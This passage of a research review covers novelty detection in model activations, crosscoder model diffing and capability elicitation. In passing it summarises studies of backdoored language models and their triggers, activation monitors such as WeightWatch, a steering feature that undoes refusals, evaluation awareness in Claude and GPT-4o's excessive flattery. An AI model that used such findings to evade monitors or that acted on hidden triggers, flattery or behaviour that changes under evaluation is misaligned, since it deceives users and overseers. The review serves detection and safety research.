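Describing the familiar inputs more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection either. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs have a mean of 0, unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the true familiar mean scores inputs by their distance from 0 and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that puts the mean far below 0 in effect ranks inputs from lowest to highest and gets 0.92. It does better only because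 the unfamiliar inputs happen to be higher than the familiar ones, and it would do very badly if they were lower.

The same conflict appeared in a ResNet's activations. Gradually replacing the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix worsened the fit to familiar images but steadily improved the detection of new kinds of object.

Bayes' rule explains why:

odds that x comes from a new source = prior odds × p(x | new source) / p(x | reference source)

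A reference set provides information only about the denominator. The numerator depends on what else might arrive, and familiar inputs can't tell us that.

### What carries over to language models

The argument is mainly about classifiers, and the conference version has the narrower title *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025). A general language model learns to predict the next token of almost any text. Because different words follow "dog" and "cat", this training encourages it to represent the difference. Complete overlap like that seen with the dogs should therefore be rarer in Llama than in a three-class classifier.

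It may still happen in a language model fine-tuned to choose between a few labels. The paper's one text experiment used such a model, a version of BART that judged whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar sentence pairs, the detectors flagged only about 5% of pairs based on image captions, no better than chance. But those detectors used the model's outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about activations.

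The problem of irrelevant directions applies fully to language models and is probably worse there. A language model may have directions for topic, tone, language and formatting, and a detector fitted only to familiar prompts has no information about which of these matter to its user. Richer activations are less likely to lack the relevant information, but they also contain more harmless differences that can trigger the detector.

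The paper's closest comparison is DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels on internet-scale data. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC on the new kinds of object was more than 5 points below perfect. Choosing the right directions would still have closed much of the gap between the best detector and the oracle.

### Activation length and the first token

Some false alarms have nothing to do with an input's content. Müller and Hein found that in some image classifiers, Mahalanobis distance largely followed the length of the activation vector. When they lengthened the vectors of unfamiliar images, a detector using this distance caught more of them, and when they shortened the vectors, it caught fewer. Rescaling all vectors to length 1 raised the share of unfamiliar images caught at a 5% false-positive rate from 57.5% to 65.1%, averaged over 44 models.

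Rescaling also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes of ordinary images. In one classifier with 1,000 classes, the falsely flagged images came from 634 classes before rescaling and 728 after.

Language models have a more extreme version of this problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in a model's residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model, the largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, while a typical number had a size of about 0.2. These values occur at the first token and the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions of the vector.

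The model needs these values, but they contain almost no information about the input because they are nearly the same whatever the text is about. The model's accuracy on five tests stayed at 68.9% when Sun and colleagues replaced the values with their averages, but fell to 36.8% when they set just four of them to zero.

A very large activation on the first token can ruin a novelty score. If a detector averages a prompt's activations over n tokens, the first token alone adds about 2,557/n to one dimension of the average, which is 128 for 20 tokens, 26 for 100 and 13 for 200.

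Suppose the reference prompts' lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 200 tokens. Their averages in this dimension then have a mean of about 18 and a standard deviation of about 4, so the average for a 20-token prompt is roughly 30 standard deviations from the mean. That adds about 900 to D², which normally fluctuates by only about 90 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The detector would flag the prompt for being short, regardless of its content.

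Using only the last token avoids the averaging but can make the detector sensitive to final punctuation. In a one-sentence text, the last token may be the first full stop, which should have a massive activation in LLaMA2-7B. Without the full stop, the last token of the same sentence should not have one. Chat models usually add formatting tokens after the user's text, which would hide this effect, but a detector for raw text would be affected.

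Newer work suggests that the problem isn't limited to old models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations in the Llama and Qwen families, and reports that they appear only in intermediate layers, which many detectors use. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a token develops massive activations when a single number entering one layer's perceptron passes a threshold. A small change at a token near that threshold could therefore make the novelty score jump.

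The obvious remedy is to leave out the affected tokens before averaging. The detector should lose little useful information, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that the properties of these tokens stay highly consistent across inputs. But which tokens to leave out depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token is affected, while in Mistral's Mixtral, words such as "and" and "of" can be affected too.

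### Templates, languages and gaps in the reference set

The format of a prompt can also largely determine its score. If every reference prompt ends with a question mark, a detector that uses the last token may flag a harmless request that ends with a colon. Changing the language also affects activations broadly. In several small GPT-2 and Pythia models, the spread of activation values alone, ignoring which dimension each value comes from, can identify Japanese text very reliably, and Spanish text and English in capital letters moderately well.

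A good check is to measure how well a simple detector does using only the surface of the prompt. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) does this for a monitor that uses a Qwen model's activations to predict how much a shortcut in a physics question affects the model's answer. The monitor reached 0.760 at its best layer, while a classifier that used only the prompt's words reached 0.651. The activations improved the score, but the words alone were enough to achieve a good part of it. The comparison also included a baseline that combined prompt length with other simple measurements.

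The same monitor averages the activations of four versions of each question. If the effects of wording are independent between versions, averaging halves the standard deviation of those effects and preserves what the versions share. A novelty detector could do the same with automatic paraphrases, although the model would have to run four times per prompt.

Other false alarms come from gaps in the reference set, which is probably what happened when Chen and colleagues tested harmless inputs from new domains. We can estimate the size of these gaps with a statistical method due to Good and Turing. If 300 of 10,000 reference prompts are each the only one of their kind, then about 3% of new ordinary prompts will be of a kind that the reference set doesn't contain. The estimate depends on how finely we define "kind", but it doesn't require any unusual examples.

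Inputs of a kind that is in the reference set can still look unusual if that kind is very varied. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a detector that models individual breeds will treat every dog as far more unusual than any cat. Similarly, a detector might keep flagging people who write fiction, because stories vary so much, and never flag a form letter.

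### Familiar features in a new combination

Unusual inputs can escape detection because every part of them is familiar. Suppose one SAE feature is active on computer code and another on Portuguese. In the reference set, 40% of prompts are English text with code, 40% are Portuguese prose and 20% are English prose. None combine Portuguese with code. If an active feature always has a strength of 1, each feature has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24, and their covariance is −0.16. The scores are:

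| Prompt | Features never seen before | D², ignoring correlation | D², full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English with code | 0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Portuguese prose | 0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| English prose | 0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Portuguese with code | 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

A count of unseen features gives all four prompts a score of zero. A score that ignores the correlation between the two features rates the new combination as only slightly more unusual than the familiar prompts. With the full covariance, the new combination clearly stands out, because the two features normally don't occur together. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, though, a difference of this size would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the score.

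Covariance also captures only relationships between pairs of features. Suppose there are three features, and every reference prompt has either none of them active or exactly two, with all four patterns equally common. Each feature is then active half the time, and no two are correlated. Every reference prompt has D² = 3, and so does a new prompt with all three features active. A nearest-neighbour score would be higher for the new prompt, since it matches no reference prompt exactly.

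A detector that instead flagged every new combination of features would flag nearly every input, because ordinary inputs contain new pairs all the time. If two independent features are each active on 0.5% of prompts, there is a 78% chance that they never occur together in 10,000 reference prompts. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that in a vision transformer, two images of the same class shared only about 9% of the features that were active on either of them.

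### Unusual inputs close to the centre

An input can also be unusual because it is too close to the reference mean. In 4,096 dimensions, Gaussian inputs have an average D² of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An input exactly at the mean has a D² of 0, which is 45 standard deviations below average, but a detector that flags only high scores gives it the lowest novelty score possible.

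Detectors can miss even simple synthetic images, such as noise or a single colour. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with such images and counted a detector as failing a test if it let at least 10% of the images pass as ordinary. Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on three models. After they rescaled the activation vectors, it failed none.

A detector can also flag both unusually high and unusually low values, as Llorente-Saguer did with angles. But a two-sided rule works only if the input is unusual in the quantity being measured. Li and colleagues point out that a point at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has a very atypical length, although the average of its coordinates is typical.

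### Adding a signal for near-OOD inputs

Near-OOD inputs are hard to detect. Shin and Kim found that near-OOD images activate the features typical of their predicted class much as real members of the class do, while far-OOD images largely fail to activate them. A score based on missing features will therefore detect far-OOD images but miss near-OOD ones.

Their method, PLUS, measures whether those typical features have an unusual pattern of strengths:

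1. Rescale the classifier's activations to length 1 and train a top-k SAE on them.
2. For each class, choose the 16 features with the highest average strength.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the class's training images in the space that these 16 directions span.
4. For a new image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance in the 16 dimensions of its predicted class.
5. Put this distance and the score of an existing detector on a common scale, and add half of the former to the latter.

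Shin and Kim combined PLUS with 18 detectors on seven image classifiers, and the near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. The table shows some of the results, and its last two columns give the share of familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of near-OOD images.

| Detector and classifier | AUROC | AUROC with PLUS | Familiar images flagged | Flagged with PLUS |
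|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, ViT-B/16 | 0.735 | 0.781 | 82% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 | 0.554 | 0.685 | 85% | 78% |
| Mahalanobis, ViT-B/16 | 0.790 | 0.809 | 66% | 64% |
| GEN (uses the spread of class probabilities), Swin-T | 0.790 | 0.816 | 64% | 61% |

The improvement is consistent, but it is small where the original detector was already good. The improved detector still flags 61% of familiar images, which is far too many for practical use. Far-OOD detection sometimes got slightly worse.

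Li and colleagues had less success combining scores. Adding a Mahalanobis score to a confidence score improved detection for some models on textures, but had no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or new kinds of object. PLUS probably does better because it adds information that the other scores dilute. The choice of directions matters, since sixteen randomly chosen SAE features hardly improved detection. But PLUS uses the same activations as the other detectors, so it can only reduce the error from irrelevant directions. No combination of scores can separate dogs from cats if their activations are identical.

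PLUS also needs a predicted class, which a chatbot doesn't have. A cluster of similar prompts could take its place, but Shin and Kim tested only image classifiers. Hofmann and colleagues greatly improved near-OOD detection on news articles by keeping token-level information, a different remedy that might combine well with PLUS.

### Saying what else might arrive

We can try to supply the numerator in Bayes' rule when it is missing. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that comparing an input's probability under two distributions is the principled way to detect OOD inputs, not just a fix for methods that use only one distribution. Relative Mahalanobis distance makes this kind of comparison.

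Li and colleagues' own argument leads to the same ratio, but they question whether anyone can choose the second (background) distribution well. In their vision transformers, relative Mahalanobis distance brought little or no improvement in detecting new kinds of object. The background came from the same training images as the reference, so it contained no information about the new objects. A large sample of web text is a more informative background for a language model, but it too may lack examples of a new type of jailbreak.

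Training on examples of unusual inputs mainly helps a classifier recognize similar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly labeled bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. Training a classifier instead to be unsure about a set of outliers lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. That loss outweighs the benefit if we want the model to cope with harmless changes.

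It may be better to specify the shift that matters than to try to detect everything unusual. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that people can believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when they have only solved a special case. They distinguish four kinds of shift (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and provide a template for stating which kind a result covers. A chatbot developer, for example, might ignore new languages and topics, and choose the reference set and layer to detect unfamiliar ways of disguising a request.

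Guerin and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, judge monitors by how many of the model's wrong predictions they catch. In their experiments, good OOD detection could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by OOD detection didn't identify the best one for catching errors. For example, Ren and colleagues' model translated 2014 news articles better than its familiar text. Flagging those articles counts as a success in an OOD test, but as a false alarm when the goal is to catch bad translations.

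## What do new activation patterns in a retrained model show?

If we run the same text through a model before and after retraining, typos and new topics can no longer cause false alarms. But almost any training changes the activations somewhat, so we still have to work out what a difference means. Model diffing addresses this by comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find out what changed.

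The simplest method is to subtract one version's activation from the other's at the same token and layer:

δ = h(after) − h(before)

A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both versions at once, so it describes each token with a single list of feature strengths f. Each feature has two directions, b for the version before retraining and a for the version after:

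h(before) ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

h(after) ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

If only the retrained model uses a feature, then b, the feature's decoder vector for the original model, should have a length close to zero. Early work with crosscoders therefore treated features with a very short b and a long a, the decoder vector for the retrained model, as concepts that the training had introduced.

### Features that only look new

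Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this interpretation is often wrong. They compared Google's Gemma 2 2B base model, which only continues text, with its chat version. They counted a crosscoder feature as chat-only if its b was at most a fifth as long as its a. Of the 73,728 features, 3,176 met this criterion, but most of those were also present in the base model.

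The cause is the penalty that keeps the descriptions short:

penalty = λ × Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖aⱼ‖)

A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the retrained model in two ways. In complete shrinkage, the base model uses the feature only a little, and the penalty shrinks the feature's decoder vector for the base model to zero. The base activations still contain the concept, but it ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model with different features.

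Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction of length 1, and its strength on some token is 3. A single shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, leaving out λ. The crosscoder could instead use one base-only feature and one chat-only feature, with a penalty of 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. The reconstruction is the same too, so both solutions have the same loss. The second makes it look as if chat training had removed one concept and added another, even though both models represent the same concept in the same way.

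Splitting the concept can even use fewer dictionary features. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 80 texts, only in the base model on 10 others, and only in the chat model on another 10. An accurate description needs a shared feature, a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Splitting needs only the base-only and chat-only features, each active on 90 texts, and gives the same loss.

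To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues take a chat-only feature's contribution, fⱼaⱼ, and find the multiplier β that makes it fit the base model's activations best. They do the same for the chat model and compare the two:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ν near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ν near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the example, the base model contains the concept on 80 of the 90 texts where the "chat-only" feature is active, so ν = 80/90 ≈ 0.89. Applying the same test separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows which artefact is responsible.

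Of the 3,176 apparently new features, 2,132 (67%) had a ν above 0.6, and only 13 had one below 0.2. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token on average. A shared concept takes up one of these places if the crosscoder uses a shared feature and two if it splits the concept, so splitting now leaves fewer places for other concepts. The table compares the two crosscoders on several pairs of models, counting a feature as false if its ν is above 0.6.

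| Retrained model | Apparently new features, with penalty | False | Apparently new features, strongest only | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical texts | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

Medical and reasoning training may still have introduced something new, despite the zeros. The second crosscoder favours shared features, because improving the reconstruction of both models by 0.6 each adds up to more than improving one model by 1.0. In the medical comparison, 13 features had a ν below 0.2 although the lengths of their directions didn't mark them as new. Giving each model its own budget of features removed the bias towards shared features, but it also made latent decoupling more common.

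### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training on one narrow subject can shift a model's activations on every subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) showed this in 33 models, fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice, which also made them misbehave more generally. Another six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

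The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded δ at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text and averaged it over the texts. Five tokens are seldom enough to tell what a text is about, so any meaning in the average must come from the fine-tuning.

They interpreted the average difference in two ways. Patchscope, an existing technique, inserts the difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, then records which tokens the model predicts. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes an answer. For one model trained on false baking facts, the top Patchscope token was "Culinary". With steering, the same model wrote about cake baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

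To measure how much this reveals, the researchers gave GPT-5 these results and let it send five prompts to both versions of a model. GPT-5 then described what the fine-tuning was for, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. GPT-5 scored at least 2 on 91% of the models and at least 4 on 30%. Without the activation results, it scored at least 2 on 39% and at least 4 on 1%, even with 50 prompts.

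A grade of 2 is a low standard. For a model trained on false facts, it requires identifying only the general topic, so the traces are much better at showing the topic of the training than what the model learned about it.

The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing "cakes" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned activation to its original value in the direction of the average difference, u, and left everything else unchanged:

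h(new) = h(after) + [u·(h(before) − h(after))]u

where u has length 1. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text. Predictions on the fine-tuning data did get worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text they improved in a Qwen and a Llama model. In a Gemma model they got slightly worse, but resetting random directions had a similar effect there.

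Another test is to add unrelated text to the training data, which makes "cakes" a bad guess for many examples. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the topic. However, the Llama model also learned the false facts less well with the extra text, which may explain some of the weakening.

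A clear trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but the lack of one is little evidence that a model's behaviour hasn't changed. Broad chat training left minimal traces or none, although it changes behaviour far more than training on a few facts about cakes does. Planting a behaviour can also leave a signal that ordinary training wouldn't, which is another reason to distrust tests on planted behaviours.

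### Monitoring directions taken from the weights

Subtracting activations can miss a backdoor if none of the texts contains its trigger. The weights change whether or not anyone has the trigger, so Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from them. They take the matrices through which each layer's attention part and perceptron write to the residual stream, and split the change in each matrix into a sum:

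W(after) − W(before) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs in direction v and writes to the residual stream in direction u. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest by σ, the size of the change, so the first few u's are the directions in which retraining most changed what the layer writes. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 for each matrix, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

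Their method, WeightWatch, then monitors the model's activations:

1. For every token, compute the cosine of the angle between its activation and each direction.
2. Record the lowest and highest values for each direction over ordinary traffic.
3. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01.
4. Widen the range to include the new value.

False alarms become rarer as the ranges fill out. If all inputs come from the same source, the n-th input has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new record at either end of a range. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this guarantees a rate of 1% only after about 256,000 inputs, but the measured rates were mostly lower than that:

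| Retrained models | Target inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, training a small set of added weights | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors, training all the weights | 93–100% | about 0.6% |
| Backdoors planted during training on human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Models trained to forget a topic | 36–95% | 0.7–1.8% |

Some of these figures are averages over several models. For individual backdoored models, Zhong and Raghunathan report that the method flagged between 44% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. They attribute the 67% in the first row to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the ordinary traffic, so the recorded ranges already covered some of the backdoor's effect.

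The size of the activation difference between the two versions was a much less reliable signal. On the five models with backdoors from human feedback, it detected between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-positive rate, while WeightWatch detected at least 98.7% on each. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from the activations, the backdoor stopped working entirely in 9 of 13 models.

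These false-positive rates are far below those of most detectors discussed so far, but WeightWatch has an easier task. It compares two known versions of a model and monitors only the directions that changed most between them. It doesn't flag inputs that are unusual only in other directions, which helps to avoid false alarms about new topics. For the same reason, it can't be expected to find a backdoor that was already in the earlier version. It would also be a poor general novelty detector, because an unfamiliar input may not involve anything that retraining changed.

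A flag also doesn't show what changed. To find out what each direction represents, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones with the most extreme values for that direction. This step makes the method depend on data again, because it can't reveal a backdoor unless some of the conversations contain the trigger.

### Comparing unrelated models

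New releases often differ in architecture from the models before them, so there may be no earlier version to subtract. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained crosscoders on pairs of unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They reserved 5% of the features for differences and let each of these reconstruct the activations of only one model.

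This design forces the reserved features to be exclusive, so their exclusivity needs a separate check. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature's direction, and steered both models with the feature. If the two models then behaved differently, they counted the feature as exclusive.

Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party that passed this check. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it made the model answer questions about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs, and the Llama feature appeared in four.

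Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, which other tests must then confirm. They also warn that "exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept. Llama, for example, has the concept of agreement with the Chinese Communist Party but no matching direction for it. Their method also performed poorly in early tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, so it isn't yet a good replacement for the crosscoders of Minder and colleagues.

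Developers have begun to use model diffing in their own audits. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it to track how signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised evaluations emerged during training, as part of the testing reported in the model's system card. They also speculate that model diffing could have revealed the excessive flattery in a 2025 update of GPT-4o before release.

### Style, topic, persona, refusal or computation

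When the training was narrow, a change of topic is the easiest change to establish, because the average difference in activations can show it on almost any text. Establishing a change of style also requires testing the model's behaviour. In the million conversations, Zhong and Raghunathan found 26 directions related to emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B, an open model. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji directions and used emoji the most, but OLMo used them far more than Llama despite having fewer directions.

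The evidence for persona and refusal is better, because researchers have found specific features and, in some cases, used them to change the model's behaviour. One chat-only feature in Gemma responds with a strength of 57 to "When were you scared?" and 16 to "When are people scared?" Others respond to different reasons for refusing, such as dangerous instructions or stereotypes.

Jiralerspong and Bricken unexpectedly found a feature for refusing on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing requests for copyrighted text, but it mostly invented the text instead of reciting it. The feature therefore controls whether the model refuses, but doesn't indicate whether the model could do what the user asks.

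Changes in computation are much harder to establish. Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the base and chat versions of Gemma their crosscoder's features explain. They added the chat version's features to the base model's activations at the middle layer, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Adding the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses than adding the features did.

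Much of the change also seems to involve conversation format. About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on these tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked features.

Even a real difference in when features are active may not involve a new concept. The crosscoder with the length penalty produced 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so both models represent the concept in the same way but use it in different situations. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned during chat training from an old one that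 now responds to different inputs. To tell them apart, we would have to trace what activates the feature in each model through the earlier layers.

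## Does a new activation pattern show a new capability?

A new activation pattern is only weak evidence of a new capability. Retraining can change a model's internals without making it better at anything. When a retrained model succeeds at something new, the earlier version could often have done the same with a better prompt or more attempts.

### What counts as a capability

A model has a capability if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt and way of choosing tokens, it reliably succeeds at a task when it tries. This definition is based on an old idea from philosophy, that someone can swim if she would swim when she tried to. A model counts as trying to add if addition explains its answers better than anything else does, so the definition doesn't require models to have intentions.

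We can check whether a model can add by changing the question. If it answers "What is 17 + 25?" with 42, it should answer 43 when we replace 25 with 26, and still answer 42 when we write "Add 17 to 25". A model that gives 42 every time isn't adding, so its first answer is no evidence that it can.

The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. A program that picked tokens at random would eventually print a proof of any theorem, but it couldn't do so reliably. Under this definition, a model can also have a capability that it seldom shows. A chat model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

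Retraining has added a capability only if the earlier version of the model would have failed under every reasonable form of elicitation. If the earlier version would have succeeded with the right prompt, retraining has only made an existing capability easier to elicit. Elicitation can include light training, and almost any model can learn almost anything with enough training, so a fair comparison sets limits on elicitation in advance, such as 256 attempts per problem and a few hours of fine-tuning.

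### Five steps from a flag to a capability

Suppose a detector flags a retrained model's activations on some set of prompts. To conclude that the model has a new capability, we need five things to be true, and each can fail:

1. The novelty score is high for a reason other than chance. Any detector also flags some ordinary prompts.
2. The activations really differ between the two versions. A crosscoder can split one shared concept into two features and make half of it look new.
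3. The difference affects the output. A change that raises the score of every possible next token by the same amount leaves all their probabilities exactly as they were.
4. The output succeeds at a task. Typos raise novelty while exam results get worse.
5. The earlier version could not do the task, even with good elicitation. A model that has lost its habit of refusing will give instructions that it could have given before.

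A new capability can also go unflagged, for instance if it combines familiar features in a new way.

Only the first two steps are about how unusual the activations are. The third needs an experiment that changes the activations. The last two don't involve activations, so ordinary testing could show that a model has a new capability without a novelty detector. A detector might still help researchers choose which tasks to test.

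### Many attempts at the same problem

The fifth step is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence on it comes from reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This greatly improves results in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to use solutions it could already find.

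Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 to 60%, pass@256 changes much less, from 92% to nearly 100%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and problems about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

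Lucky guesses could produce this result, since a model given many attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and for 24 at least one solution was sound. The trained model also answered 25 correctly, with at least one sound solution for 23. Guessing is even less plausible for the programming problems, where an answer has to pass every test.

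They also argue that the trained model's solutions already lie within the base model's range, because the base model assigns them a low perplexity. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison used only two problems and perplexity averages over the whole text. If the base model gives one crucial step in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that step raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never take it.

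The results for repeated attempts are more convincing, but one success in 256 attempts isn't reliable. Such a success shows that the base model can produce a correct solution, and better elicitation may make it do so often. Where a program can check the answers, the base model and the checker together already form a reliable system. Without a checker, someone would have to pick the right solution out of 256. So part of the disagreement is about how much help a model can have and still count as able to do the task.

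### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the same thing inside the models. They suspected that base models already have the separate operations that reasoning requires, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that training mostly teaches them when to use each one. To test this, they built a hybrid of a base model and its reasoning version:

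1. Collect the reasoning model's written solutions and average its activations over each sentence.
2. Train a very small sparse autoencoder on these averages. It has only 5 to 15 features, and each serves as a category of reasoning step.
3. For each category, train a vector that makes the base model continue as the reasoning model would when it is added to the base model's activations.
4. Let the base model write a solution. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, use the reasoning model's activation to pick a category, and add that category's vector to the base model.

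The hybrid is judged by how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model it closes. The table shows some of the results.

| Base model and type of training | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
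| Qwen2.5 32B, distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distillation | GSM8K | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |

On average, the hybrid closed 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, which are fine-tuned on solutions written by a stronger model, but that figure seems to include one model that had both kinds of training. The average for the four purely distilled models is about 8%.

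Yue and colleagues found the same contrast by counting solved problems. A distilled model solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. This makes their other results more credible, because it shows that comparing models over repeated attempts can detect an added ability.

However, the hybrid also depends on the reasoning model, which determines at every token whether to intervene and in which direction. Venhoff and colleagues reply that the vectors can't simply encode the answer, because there are so few of them and the hybrid adds them at only about 5 to 12% of tokens. But 30 interventions, each chosen from ten categories, could carry about 100 bits of information, while a three-digit answer needs about 10. It is unclear whether the interventions carry any information about the answer in practice. Testing a hybrid whose categories came from the base model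 alone would settle this.

Even if nothing leaks, knowing when to check a result could be a capability. Someone who knows every rule of algebra but not when to apply them can't solve equations. The result therefore suggests that reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing operations, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds no capability.

For the trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the hybrid closed about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49 to 60% on the two harder sets. The rest of the gap could reflect a new capability, or the vectors could be too crude to close it. Venhoff and colleagues mention the second possibility for the distilled models, and it applies here too.

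### When training adds something

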